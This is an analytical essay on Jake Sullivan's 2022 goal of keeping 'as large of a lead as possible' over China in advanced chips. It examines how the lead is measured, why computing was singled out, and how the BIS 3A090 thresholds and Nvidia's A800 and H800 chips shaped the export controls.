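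Sullivan's remarks in January 2024 are harder to interpret. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls would have to evolve as technology did, but that "the standards underlying our controls" would "remain constant". He probably meant that the purpose would stay the same while officials corrected the technical details. He could also have meant that the threshold would stay fixed, but a fixed threshold would need updating only to close gaps. He did not promise to raise the limit as the state of the art advanced, as officials would have done under the old practice.

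### What the lead is measured in

Sullivan's old and new aims may refer to different kinds of lead. "A couple of generations" refers to generations of chips, but "as large of a lead as possible" could refer to a lead in years, chip performance, the number of chips or the AI systems trained on them.

China has barely advanced when measured in manufacturing generations. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes SMIC as "stuck" at 7 nanometres for years because it cannot buy the newest lithography machines. If only generations matter, this is a success for US policy, since each new generation elsewhere widens the gap by one.

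The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports other measures of the lead that Sullivan gave at a Harvard forum in October 2026. He said that China made only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access brought its effective share closer to 40 percent. That is a lead of about 25 to one in chips made but, if the 40 percent is also relative to Nvidia's output, only about two and a half to one in chips that Chinese companies can use. Sullivan put the American lead in the most advanced AI at "six months or so".

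To widen the lead in chips made, a government would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. To widen the lead in chips used, it would also have to pursue smugglers and stop Chinese companies from renting computers abroad, which McGuire said was still legal in 2026, even on American cloud services.

Sullivan has since said that the lead in AI matters most. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he explained the 2022 sentence by saying that a significant lead in compute would help the United States to "sustain and extend a lead in the development of AI", particularly for national security. He added that counting each side's chips was not enough, because what mattered was how they translated into a long-term advantage in AI, and that this story was "yet to be fully written".

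It is also unclear how much a lead in AI matters. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's interviewer, argued that a lead of three to six months mattered little, because countries might differ by more than that in how quickly their economies and armed forces adopt AI. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would outweigh any difference in adoption. He added that China would be ahead if it had equally good models and adopted AI faster. His answer is reasonable, but it supports a lead of a particular size, and Sullivan had declined to name one.

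Sullivan and Tal Feldman addressed this uncertainty in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which appears on another site as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that people who prioritize the most advanced AI assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while people who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Being first is worth much less if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months. They wrote that strategy should start from "a clear definition of success", which the 2022 sentence did not contain.

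Some advantages also fall outside all of these measures. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan wrote that China was pursuing a different theory of power, based on production, scale and control of critical inputs. A country that is years behind in chips could still stop its rival's factories by withholding a mineral.

### Whose lead it is

Sullivan said that "we" must maintain the lead, but American companies do not lead in every part of the industry. In a speech at the Brookings Institution (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023), he acknowledged that the United States made only about 10 percent of the world's chips and that the most advanced ones were mostly made elsewhere.

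The lead over China therefore belongs to a group of countries that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States the legal means to defend it. In the Brookings speech, Sullivan described his goal as an industrial base that the United States and its partners could "invest in and rely upon together". If "we" meant Americans alone, the government could also increase its lead by holding back Taiwan, but nobody was proposing that.

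A new American chip factory may do nothing to widen the gap between China and the state of the art. When TSMC builds a factory in Arizona with a process it already uses in Taiwan, the American share of production rises and a war over Taiwan would do less damage, but China is as far behind as before. The factory subsidies can therefore serve a different goal from the export controls, which are supposed to widen the gap, even though the two are often described as halves of one policy.

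### Two hard cases

Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy a very large number of chips that are three generations old. A two-generation rule would allow the sale. If each of these chips has an eighth of the performance of the newest, 800,000 of them have the same raw performance as 100,000 of the newest. The company would lose some performance in linking the chips together and would pay more for electricity, but it would still have a very large amount of compute. The officials who decontrolled computers in 2002 had faced the same problem with clusters of weak machines.

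An official seeking the largest possible lead in compute would refuse the order or limit its size. By the same logic, the official should refuse even a small order, since any sale gives China a little more compute, unless the money would help American companies advance by more. But Sullivan told The Wire China that the United States still let China buy many kinds of chips for gaming, electronics and other commercial uses. In practice he accepted that some compute was too unimportant to restrict, but he did not say how much.

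Counting generations back from the state of the art can also understate how much a buyer gains from an older chip. Nvidia's H200, which Trump agreed to let China buy, was the best chip of the previous generation. In a media briefing, the Council on Foreign Relations called it six times better than the best chip then available to China.

The other hard case is a control that slows both countries. Such a control succeeds on Sullivan's terms only if it slows China more than it slows the United States. Suppose that American AI improves by 10 points a year and Chinese AI by 8, so that the lead grows by 2. If a ban on sales cuts the American figure to 9, because companies have less money for research, and the Chinese figure to 5, the lead grows by 4 points a year. The ban has succeeded, even though the United States is advancing more slowly. If the ban instead cuts the figures to 7 and 6, the lead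 grows by only 1 point a year, and the ban has failed even though it has slowed China.

People disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. Triolo cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls "impose significant costs" on the American companies whose technology they are meant to protect. Sullivan, in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, said he did not expect a long-term commercial cost because demand in the rest of the world was so great. He said Nvidia had been worth less than $400 billion when it objected to the 2022 controls and was now worth several trillion. That growth is good evidence against predictions that the controls would ruin Nvidia, but it doesn't show how much the company would have earned without them, or how equipment makers have fared.

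Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* objects more broadly that officials have to weigh the lead they want to keep against other interests, such as American dominance of world markets. Sullivan did so himself in office, but the phrase "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't specify how much of any other interest is worth giving up for a larger lead.

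### "Small yard, high fence" and later restatements

Sullivan's best-known qualification of the aim is "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of technologies the government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. At Brookings in April 2023, Sullivan said the restrictions covered a "narrow slice of technology" that could tilt the military balance. He rejected China's description of them as a "technology blockade", but did not discuss the size of the lead.

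In January 2024 Sullivan told the Council on Foreign Relations that the measures were "not about holding anybody back". Stephen Hadley, who had been George W. Bush's national security adviser, asked whether the United States should be candid that some of them would hurt the Chinese economy. Sullivan did not deny that they would, but answered that China had long taken measures in the name of national security that hurt American workers and companies. He seems to have seen the harm as a side effect. That position is coherent, but the motive makes no difference to whether a company in Shenzhen can buy a chip.

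In October 2024, back at Brookings, Sullivan called the fence "high, as it should be" (Medill on the Hill, *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls*, 2024). He also warned against returning to the Cold War, when rival powers had almost no trade with each other.

After leaving office, Sullivan spoke more freely about the lead. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he said that the most advanced AI would confer advantages that America "should never surrender", and that controls on chips and equipment "should not be up for negotiation". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast from the same year, Nathan Labenz suggested that the goal of the controls had shifted. In his account, supporters had first wanted to deny China military applications, then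 the ability to build the best AI models, and now hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He asked whether the United States was trying to deny Chinese people AI doctors.

Sullivan said it was not, and that the purpose had always been to deny a competitor an input for national security. He agreed that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had changed his view of "what exactly is inside the yard". He accepted that the chips also had civilian uses, but said Chinese technology companies were so close to the military that no one could enforce a rule allowing civilian use but forbidding military use. The policy's effects therefore had to be broader than its narrow purpose.

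In March 2026, Bob Davis of The Wire China told Sullivan that the two phrases seemed "quite different". Sullivan replied that the yard was small because it held only high-end technologies with national security applications, and that the theory for deciding what to sell among those was "don't just go one generation behind". Taken literally, that would allow a two-generation rule, which he had rejected in 2022. He was speaking loosely, and in the same interview he said that the H200 belonged inside the yard. But he again described the aim without saying how large a lead would be enough.

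The two phrases are compatible, because "small yard" limits which technologies the government restricts, not how far ahead it tries to stay in them. A country could seek an unlimited lead in a single kind of chip and trade freely in everything else. With chips, however, the edge of the yard is a technical threshold, so the yard grows as chips improve unless officials raise the threshold. In the invented example, two generations of chips are above the threshold at the start and five are above it six years later.

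Triolo makes a similar complaint about the actual rules. The October 2022 controls treated logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced, when the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. Triolo also argues that the yard came to cover whole supply chains, including those for wind turbines and batteries, but this is less convincing as an account of the speech. Sullivan did call leadership in clean energy a national security imperative, but his examples of technologies needing the largest possible lead were advanced logic and memory chips. He also told Schneider that he had turned down a suggestion from someone he respected in the technology field for a "big yard" that included older kinds of chips.

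At the Harvard forum in October 2026, Sullivan raised a concern that was not in the 2022 speech. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid "a race to the bottom", in which the United States and China were each so intent on winning that neither would take the steps needed to make AI safe. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he expected that the two governments would eventually have to negotiate. Such an agreement might require the United States to accept a smaller lead than it could get.

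## Why computing was singled out

The one reason Sullivan gave for wanting the largest possible lead was the "foundational nature" of certain technologies, and his examples were advanced logic and memory chips. He did not define "foundational," but he used it for technologies that many others depend on, so a country that gets better at one also gets better at much else. Electricity is an obvious example. A better jet engine is also valuable, but mainly to people who build and fly aircraft.

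Earlier in the speech, Sullivan had called three families of technology "force multipliers" and "foundational sectors": computing (in which he included chips, quantum information systems and AI), biotechnology and biomanufacturing, and clean energy. But when he discussed export controls, he mentioned only chips. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, recalled Sullivan applying the phrase "as large of a lead as possible" to computing, biology and clean energy. This doesn't match the text the White House published, but the mistake is understandable because Sullivan had called leadership in each family a national security imperative.

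He gave different reasons for choosing each family. Advances in computing, he said, were leading to discoveries in "virtually every scientific field" and driving economic growth and military modernisation. Biotechnology, together with computing, would bring new medicines and materials. Clean energy would help the climate, create jobs and make the country's energy supply more secure. Computing was the only family he connected with military modernisation, and the only one he described as helping another.

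### The argument and where it came from

A small group of researchers brought the case for treating computing differently into the government in 2021. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written about chips and AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Chris McGuire had led research at NSCAI. The Wire China reported that as early as the presidential transition they had instructions to start work on controls on chipmaking equipment, and that they extended the plan to AI chips. Biden wanted the controls to be narrow. But four people who knew of his instructions said he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

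Nobody in the administration published the argument as a list of premises, but it can be reconstructed from what these officials wrote and said:

1. Compute largely determines how fast a country advances in AI, and AI speeds up work in many other fields, including military ones.
2. Gains in AI build on one another, so a larger lead is always worth more than a smaller one.
3. China's armed forces can get hold of chips that American companies sell to Chinese civilians.
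4. The United States and its allies control steps in making chips that China cannot yet do for itself.

Sullivan's conclusion depends on all four. If gains in AI did not build up, a fixed lead might be enough. If the United States could keep civilian chips away from the Chinese military, it could go on selling to civilians. If China could make everything itself, an American ban would achieve nothing, no matter how valuable the lead was.

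### Compute and AI

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan explained that modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions, and that this takes data, algorithms and computing power. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020, he wrote that policymakers neglected computing power, although it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Chips are easier for a government to control than data or algorithms. They have to be made in a factory and can be stopped at the port, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds.

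The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, traces the idea to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Supporters of "compute governance" wanted to control how AI developed by restricting hardware, and only gradually settled on China as the main target. This history helps explain why a few officials had a worked-out theory of AI and chips in 2021, when most of the government was focused on the pandemic and Afghanistan.

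CSET reported that the compute used by record-breaking AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. This growth didn't establish that the extra compute was making the models better. In 2020, Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, published better evidence. They found "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and compute used to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's errors by roughly the same percentage, so a developer who wants steady improvement has to keep multiplying the compute. In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that was much larger than its predecessor and plainly better.

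In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that the paper and GPT-3 had been enough to convince him and others who were about to join the administration. But he said that in 2021 he could not have proved to anyone that AI would matter so much for national security. The scaling laws described how well a model predicted text, so officials had to judge for themselves whether a model that was better at this would also be useful to an army or an intelligence service.

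CSET had called the growth in compute unsustainable because of the cost, the supply of hardware and the engineering involved. It was right that the rate would not last, but compute kept growing. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the compute needed for a leading training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, it would have grown about 300-fold between 2018 and 2022. If chips double in performance every two years, better chips would account for a factor of four, and developers would have to get most of the rest by using more chips or running them for longer. So both the number of chips a country can buy and their generation matter.

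Memory matters because an AI chip can work only as fast as it receives data. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM stacked close to the processor. Buchanan said at CSIS that the importance of this memory was beginning to show in 2022 and had grown quickly since. The administration did not restrict it until December 2024, and he has said he would have liked to act earlier.

Buchanan and Sullivan were both speaking after ChatGPT had made AI famous, and people tend to remember having more foresight than they did. Buchanan's 2020 essay is evidence of his foresight. Sullivan told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". His 2022 speech gives this some support, because he credited the new scientific discoveries to "computing hardware, algorithmic design, and large-scale datasets", the three parts of Buchanan's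 triad. But he didn't say that a lead in chips would produce a lead in AI. When CSIS asked Buchanan in 2024 whether officials had been thinking about the most advanced AI in 2022, he spoke only for himself.

In an October 2024 speech at the National Defense University, Sullivan used protein research to support the claim that AI speeds up other fields. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, mostly by hand and sometimes over years. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. This is a good example of a foundational technology but a weaker argument for enormous data centres, because DeepMind's model was small compared with the largest language models of the time.

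### Better algorithms and DeepSeek

If compute and algorithms both contribute to AI, a country short of one can try to make up for it with the other. In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many reasoning tests, apparently at a much lower cost. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, or even that they had led Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently.

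Six months earlier, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Allen 2025, *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee). Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who used to work on AI at the Defense Department, attributes this to the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. The H800 is probably only part of the explanation. Its main handicap was in passing data between chips, and a gap of two to four times suggests that Chinese training methods were also less efficient. DeepSeek didn't need anyone's permission to improve its methods, and it had done so by 2025.

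Liang spoke before R1's release, so we can't tell from his complaint whether better methods later solved the problem. In May 2025, four months after the release, Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources "the most severe problem" and said that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Both men had little to gain by telling Washington that its policy was working, though executives have many reasons to complain about shortages.

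The best reply to the argument from DeepSeek is that anyone can use a better algorithm. Suppose that American companies have ten times as much compute as a Chinese rival, and the rival finds a way to get the same results with a quarter of the compute. The American advantage shrinks from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. Once the Americans adopt the method, their advantage returns to 10 to 1, and everyone's models are better. DeepSeek published its models and described many of its methods, so American companies could adopt them quickly. The reply fails if one side can keep its methods secret, or if extra compute eventually improves models so little that a tenfold advantage hardly matters.

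Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of AI. A country without enough compute to match this year's best model may be able to match it next year. Denying a rival compute can therefore delay it, but is unlikely to keep it below a given level for good. Buchanan seems to accept this. He told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of the policy was that a lead "buys us time", and that the United States would get "zero points" if it did not use it.

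CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a different objection, that a country's total compute is the wrong measure. The United States had three times as many AI chips as China, and a larger advantage in performance. But China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the best American model. The study judged that China had access to enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000, and possibly to keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000.

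Whether that remains true depends on how fast the requirement grows. At 4.2 times a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips this year would need 420,000 of the same chips next year and almost 1.8 million the year after, if it runs for the same length of time. An American company can reduce the number by buying newer chips, but a Chinese company that can get only the old model needs all of them. Allen told the senators that the largest cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 AI chips and that its owner planned to go beyond a million. China could still gather its chips in one place, but that would leave fewer for the other companies that want to use AI.

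### Whether any lead is large enough

In 2001, a two-generation lag in chips was a handicap that stayed about the same size as long as the lag did. If gains in AI build on one another, a country that is behind will also progress more slowly. Sullivan wrote in *The Tech High Ground* that advanced chips supply the computing power for a lasting lead in AI, which then speeds up "virtually every other domain of science and military power". CFR's podcast with McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, gives a military example. The side with the better AI will have the advantage in both attacking and defending computer networks, so being a close second may not offer much protection.

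If AI helps its owners build better AI, a lead could grow by itself, so a modest early lead might be enough. The case for the largest possible lead is stronger if gains build up but rivals can copy them, because the leader then keeps losing part of its advantage and has to replace it.

Officials also had to allow for the possibility that progress would slow. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's geopolitical importance depends on its trajectory. If scaling laws continue to hold, as many leaders of AI companies expect, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years. Sullivan said in 2024 that he had met experts who expected AI to keep improving exponentially and others who thought it had levelled off or soon would. He said that as national security adviser he had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities.

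That suggests the premise is easier to defend as insurance. If AI levels off, the United States will have given up some sales for a lead worth less than it hoped. If AI keeps accelerating, a country that settled for being slightly ahead could regret it badly. Insuring against that is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't require believing that every extra month of lead is worth any sacrifice. But insurance is only worth buying at a reasonable price, so the argument supports a large lead more readily than a lead "as large as possible".

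Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls made sense without assuming AI would match human abilities across the board. He said that when officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before they even considered very powerful AI. He is right that these uses can justify a control, and the reasons written into the rules were of this kind. But they are a weaker basis for Sullivan's open-ended aim, because beyond some point more computing makes little difference to designing a warhead.

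### Civilian buyers and military users

The usual objection to linking advanced chips with national security is that weapons mostly run on old chips. GAO made this point about the F-22 in 2002. Sullivan's account of Russia putting dishwasher chips in military equipment can also support it, since those chips work, though not very well.

Supporters of the controls answer that the important chips are in the data centre. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, also by Allen, cites Project Maven, which the Defense Department set up in 2017 to adopt AI faster. The project's staff had to build their own system because they found the department's existing computers completely unsuited to modern AI. Maven's budget eventually grew to more than $250 million a year, and a significant share of that went to computing. The same kind of chip also works well for simulating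 hypersonic missiles and nuclear explosions.

This answer is good for AI but less convincing for nuclear weapons, because ordinary computers long ago passed the level that the Energy Department said in 2001 would help China's weapons designers. More compute may produce better simulations, but China already has far more than the 2001 level.

The United States had already tried to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military while still selling them to everyone else. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* reports that in 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university then built new supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which it obtained through shell companies.

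Researchers at CSET reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. The Wall Street Journal later found that China's leading nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, makes it harder to tell military buyers from civilian ones. The Biden administration concluded that it could keep the chips from the military only by blocking sales to everyone in China.

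The contracts are strong evidence that the Chinese military wanted American chips and could get them. They are weaker evidence for a ban on the whole country, because a weapons institute may need only a few hundred chips, which smugglers can supply under almost any rule. Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of chips or more, and that many are much harder to buy through shell companies. A national ban is therefore better suited to slowing China's AI companies than to keeping chips from its weapons laboratories, although most of the evidence officials could cite was about the military's own purchases.

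Nvidia has objected that its commercial sales are no more of a threat than "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks", which an army could also use. It has a point, because military-civil fusion applies to trucks as much as to chips, and the United States could sell China very little if possible military use were enough to block a sale. The case for treating chips differently has to depend on what they can do, and therefore on whether AI is as important as Buchanan and his colleagues believed.

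### Chips compared with biotechnology and clean energy

Biotechnology and clean energy are also foundational, at least in Sullivan's looser sense. He told Schneider that he had made a point of following biotechnology, quantum computing and the clean energy transition as well as chips. The table shows how each of the three families measured up to the premises in 2022 and soon after. The entries are judgements, and some are less certain than others.

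| Premise | Computing | Biotechnology | Clean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many other fields depend on it | Yes, above all through AI | Partly: medicine, farming, materials | Yes, as a source of power and batteries |
| Gains build on one another | Yes, while AI keeps improving | Probably | Yes, but in China's favour |
| Civilian technology can reach the Chinese military | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and its allies control steps China cannot replace | Yes, several | A few, in specialised equipment | Few, and China controls others |

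The third row is the same in every column because it describes how China is organised rather than a particular technology. The clearest difference is in the last row. China makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has about three-quarters of battery-cell manufacturing capacity, according to *The Tech High Ground*. Sullivan wrote that after capturing the supply chain, China had raced ahead in inventing better batteries. An American ban on selling battery technology to China would do little. To gain a lead in clean energy, the United States has to build its own factories, which the administration was trying to do in 2022 with the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act.

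Biotechnology is a closer case. The administration later restricted exports of what Sullivan calls "exquisite biotechnology equipment", but American companies had come to rely on contractors in China for research and trials, which gave China some leverage in return. Buchanan recalled Jason Matheny, a former head of CSET who had also joined the White House, asking whether there were ten other things like chips. They found a few, including biology equipment, but Buchanan said that chips, chipmaking equipment and AI offered "by far the highest leverage".

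Jet engines have obvious military uses and are extremely hard to make, so they are a natural thing to control. CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026) notes that China still cannot produce a certified jet engine, although it made progress in AI despite its shortage of chips. But better engines, unlike better computers, do not help a country develop medicines or break codes, so an official could reasonably be content with a fixed lead in engines.

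The United States and its allies were strong in several parts of the chip industry. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Three companies based in the United States dominated chip design software, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together accounted for nearly 90 percent of sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. Buchanan said at CSIS that his group had recognised that the American position was "extraordinarily strong", in partnership with Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

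A country could lose such a position, as the history of solar power shows. Allen told the senators that the United States never restricted the machines for making solar cells, and that China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leader within China in both solar and chipmaking equipment, but China has come much further in solar. Allen attributed this mainly to the far greater complexity of chipmaking equipment, and did not claim that export controls would have stopped China's rise in solar power. His comparison suggests that the advantage in chips lasts because the work is so difficult, and will shrink as China learns to do it.

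Banning sales of foreign machines to China may help Chinese suppliers learn faster, because a Chinese company that can buy a foreign machine has less reason to help a domestic supplier improve its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described a long debate among American officials over whether to damage China's capabilities at once or preserve American leverage for later. With the October 2022 rules, the government bet that the immediate damage would be worth the loss of leverage.

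Supporters of the rules replied that China had already decided to replace foreign chips. It had announced more than $100 billion in subsidies in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for replacing imports with domestic products. But that decision did not ensure that China was able to replace them, which also depends on whether its companies are willing to buy inferior domestic machines. Gina Raimondo, whose department wrote the rules, said near the end of her time as commerce secretary that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

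### The best model and the best use of it

A country might have the most chips and the best AI and still gain less from them than its rival. Buchanan divided the competition into three contests: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to work for national security. He said compute really helps with the first. He was "deathly afraid" of repeating the history of the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used to much greater effect at the start of the Second. Sullivan gave the National Defense University the same warning in 2024, saying the United States could have the best team and lose "because we didn't put it on the field".

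Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) goes further by questioning whether the two countries have the same goal. American companies lead in large models and the software built around them, while China leads in what the commentary calls physical AI, which includes robots. Chinese policymakers also have an incentive to cut costs and make better use of the compute they have. If China gains more from installing good-enough AI in its factories than from having the best model, a large American lead at the frontier may matter less than Sullivan assumed.

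Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, answered in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that wide use takes compute as well. A developer trains a model once, but every later query takes more computation, so a country that adopts AI widely needs chips for all its users. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls and competes with Chinese companies. Tencent has the opposite interests, but Wang's 2025 remark was also about adoption.

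The reply covers only part of the objection. Buchanan compared the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to factory owners who had to redesign their buildings to take advantage of engines and electricity. If an agency takes two years to approve a new model for classified work, the model will be two years old before the agency can use it, however many chips the country has.

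## How the new aim shaped the limits on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used numerical thresholds in control-list entry 3A090 to define which AI chips Chinese buyers could no longer have. A chip falls under the entry only if it both calculates above a certain rate and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

For the first condition, BIS multiplies the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The limit is 4,800. BIS includes the length because a typical AI chip can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which are more precise, so a simple count of operations would make the same chip look twice as powerful at 8 bits. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16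 bits. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts.

BIS uses the highest calculation rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and assumes that every part of the chip is working at the same time. It makes one allowance in the seller's favour, which is that it doesn't count the extra speed some chips gain by skipping the zeros in a table of numbers. Nvidia advertises double the usual rate for such calculations.

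The second condition covers data moving in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except those to its working memory. According to Gregory Allen's analysis for CSIS, officials wanted to restrict chips meant to work together in data centres, but not the powerful chips in video game consoles, which work singly. The largest AI models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide them among many chips that constantly pass results to each other. If the chips communicate slowly, they spend much of their time waiting for data, however fast they calculate.

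### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, only 4 percent above the limit. Its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. The table shows the test results for this and other Nvidia chips. The speeds are Nvidia's published figures for the most powerful version of each chip, and the scores are calculated from them. The last column previews the October 2023 revision.

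| Chip | Operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | Score | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Restricted in October 2022 | Restricted in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No | No |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 (2022) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 (2023) | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
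| RTX 4090 (2022) | 330 | 5,280 | 64 | No | Yes |

In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described it as essentially the A100 with a slower link. Its score is still above 4,800, but its link runs at 400 gigabytes per second, which does not meet the second condition for control, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. According to Euronews (2022), Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Entry 3A090 also covers chips that "are programmable to have" the faster link, so Nvidia could not have complied by using a software setting that customers could reverse.

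Nvidia knew about both halves of the test six weeks before BIS published the numbers. In the filing that Shacknews quoted, the company told investors that the letter of 26 August also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so its engineers had probably designed it in response to the letter. The company declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip, and the department declined to comment.

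The H800, which followed in 2023, exposed a bigger problem. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with a slow enough link could have any score. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, and more than three times as fast as the A100 that BIS had just banned. A strict two-generation rule would have limited Chinese customers to the V100. For most of 2023, the first rules written after Sullivan's speech therefore let China buy better chips than the old practice would have. The H800's only important handicap was its slow link, which hampered the training of large models.

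Nvidia could also have brought the A100 under the limit by slowing the chip's calculations by 5 percent and keeping the fast link, which would have lowered the score to about 4,740. This would have been a smaller sacrifice than losing a third of the link's speed. But the same method would have cut the H100's performance by about 70 percent, while a slower link worked for any chip Nvidia might design.

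### All buyers in China, and factories elsewhere

BIS required a licence for every shipment of a 3A090 chip to China and reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. The exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or friendly countries applied only to chipmaking items so, as Allen pointed out, even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer buy the chips. BIS expected the chip controls to bring in 1,600 more applications a year, a surprisingly high number for a near-ban. In February 2024 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted products to China (Fortune (2024)).

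Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, BIS also wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. It covers a foreign-made chip powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on either, and the seller knows the chip is going to China. It also applies when the chip is going into a computer bound for China.

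The rule covers chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that a Chinese company could no longer have TSMC make such a chip and sell it back. BIS also required a licence to send the design out of China, for example to Taiwan, if a company based in China had developed it with certain American software. BIS said it did this because earlier chips designed by Chinese companies had ended up supporting the Chinese military.

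BIS applied a stricter version to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii, the National University of Defense Technology and seven national supercomputing centres. Allen concluded that these organisations could no longer have chips of any kind made abroad. He was surprised that Cambricon, a capable designer of AI chips, was not among the 28, since its customers included suppliers of supercomputers to the Chinese military.

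These rules also weakened the main argument officials had once used for raising export limits. In 2002 the Bush administration raised the threshold for computers largely because it expected foreign companies to sell equivalent ones. Estevez still accepted the principle, telling CNAS that if he stopped an American company from shipping something "ubiquitous in the world", he was "really not doing anything". But the foreign direct product rule let BIS stop nearly every foreign supplier as well. It could not stop a factory in China that already had the equipment it needed, so the chip limits depended on the equipment limits in the same rules.

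### The supercomputer limit

BIS also restricted chips below the 3A090 limits if they were going into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

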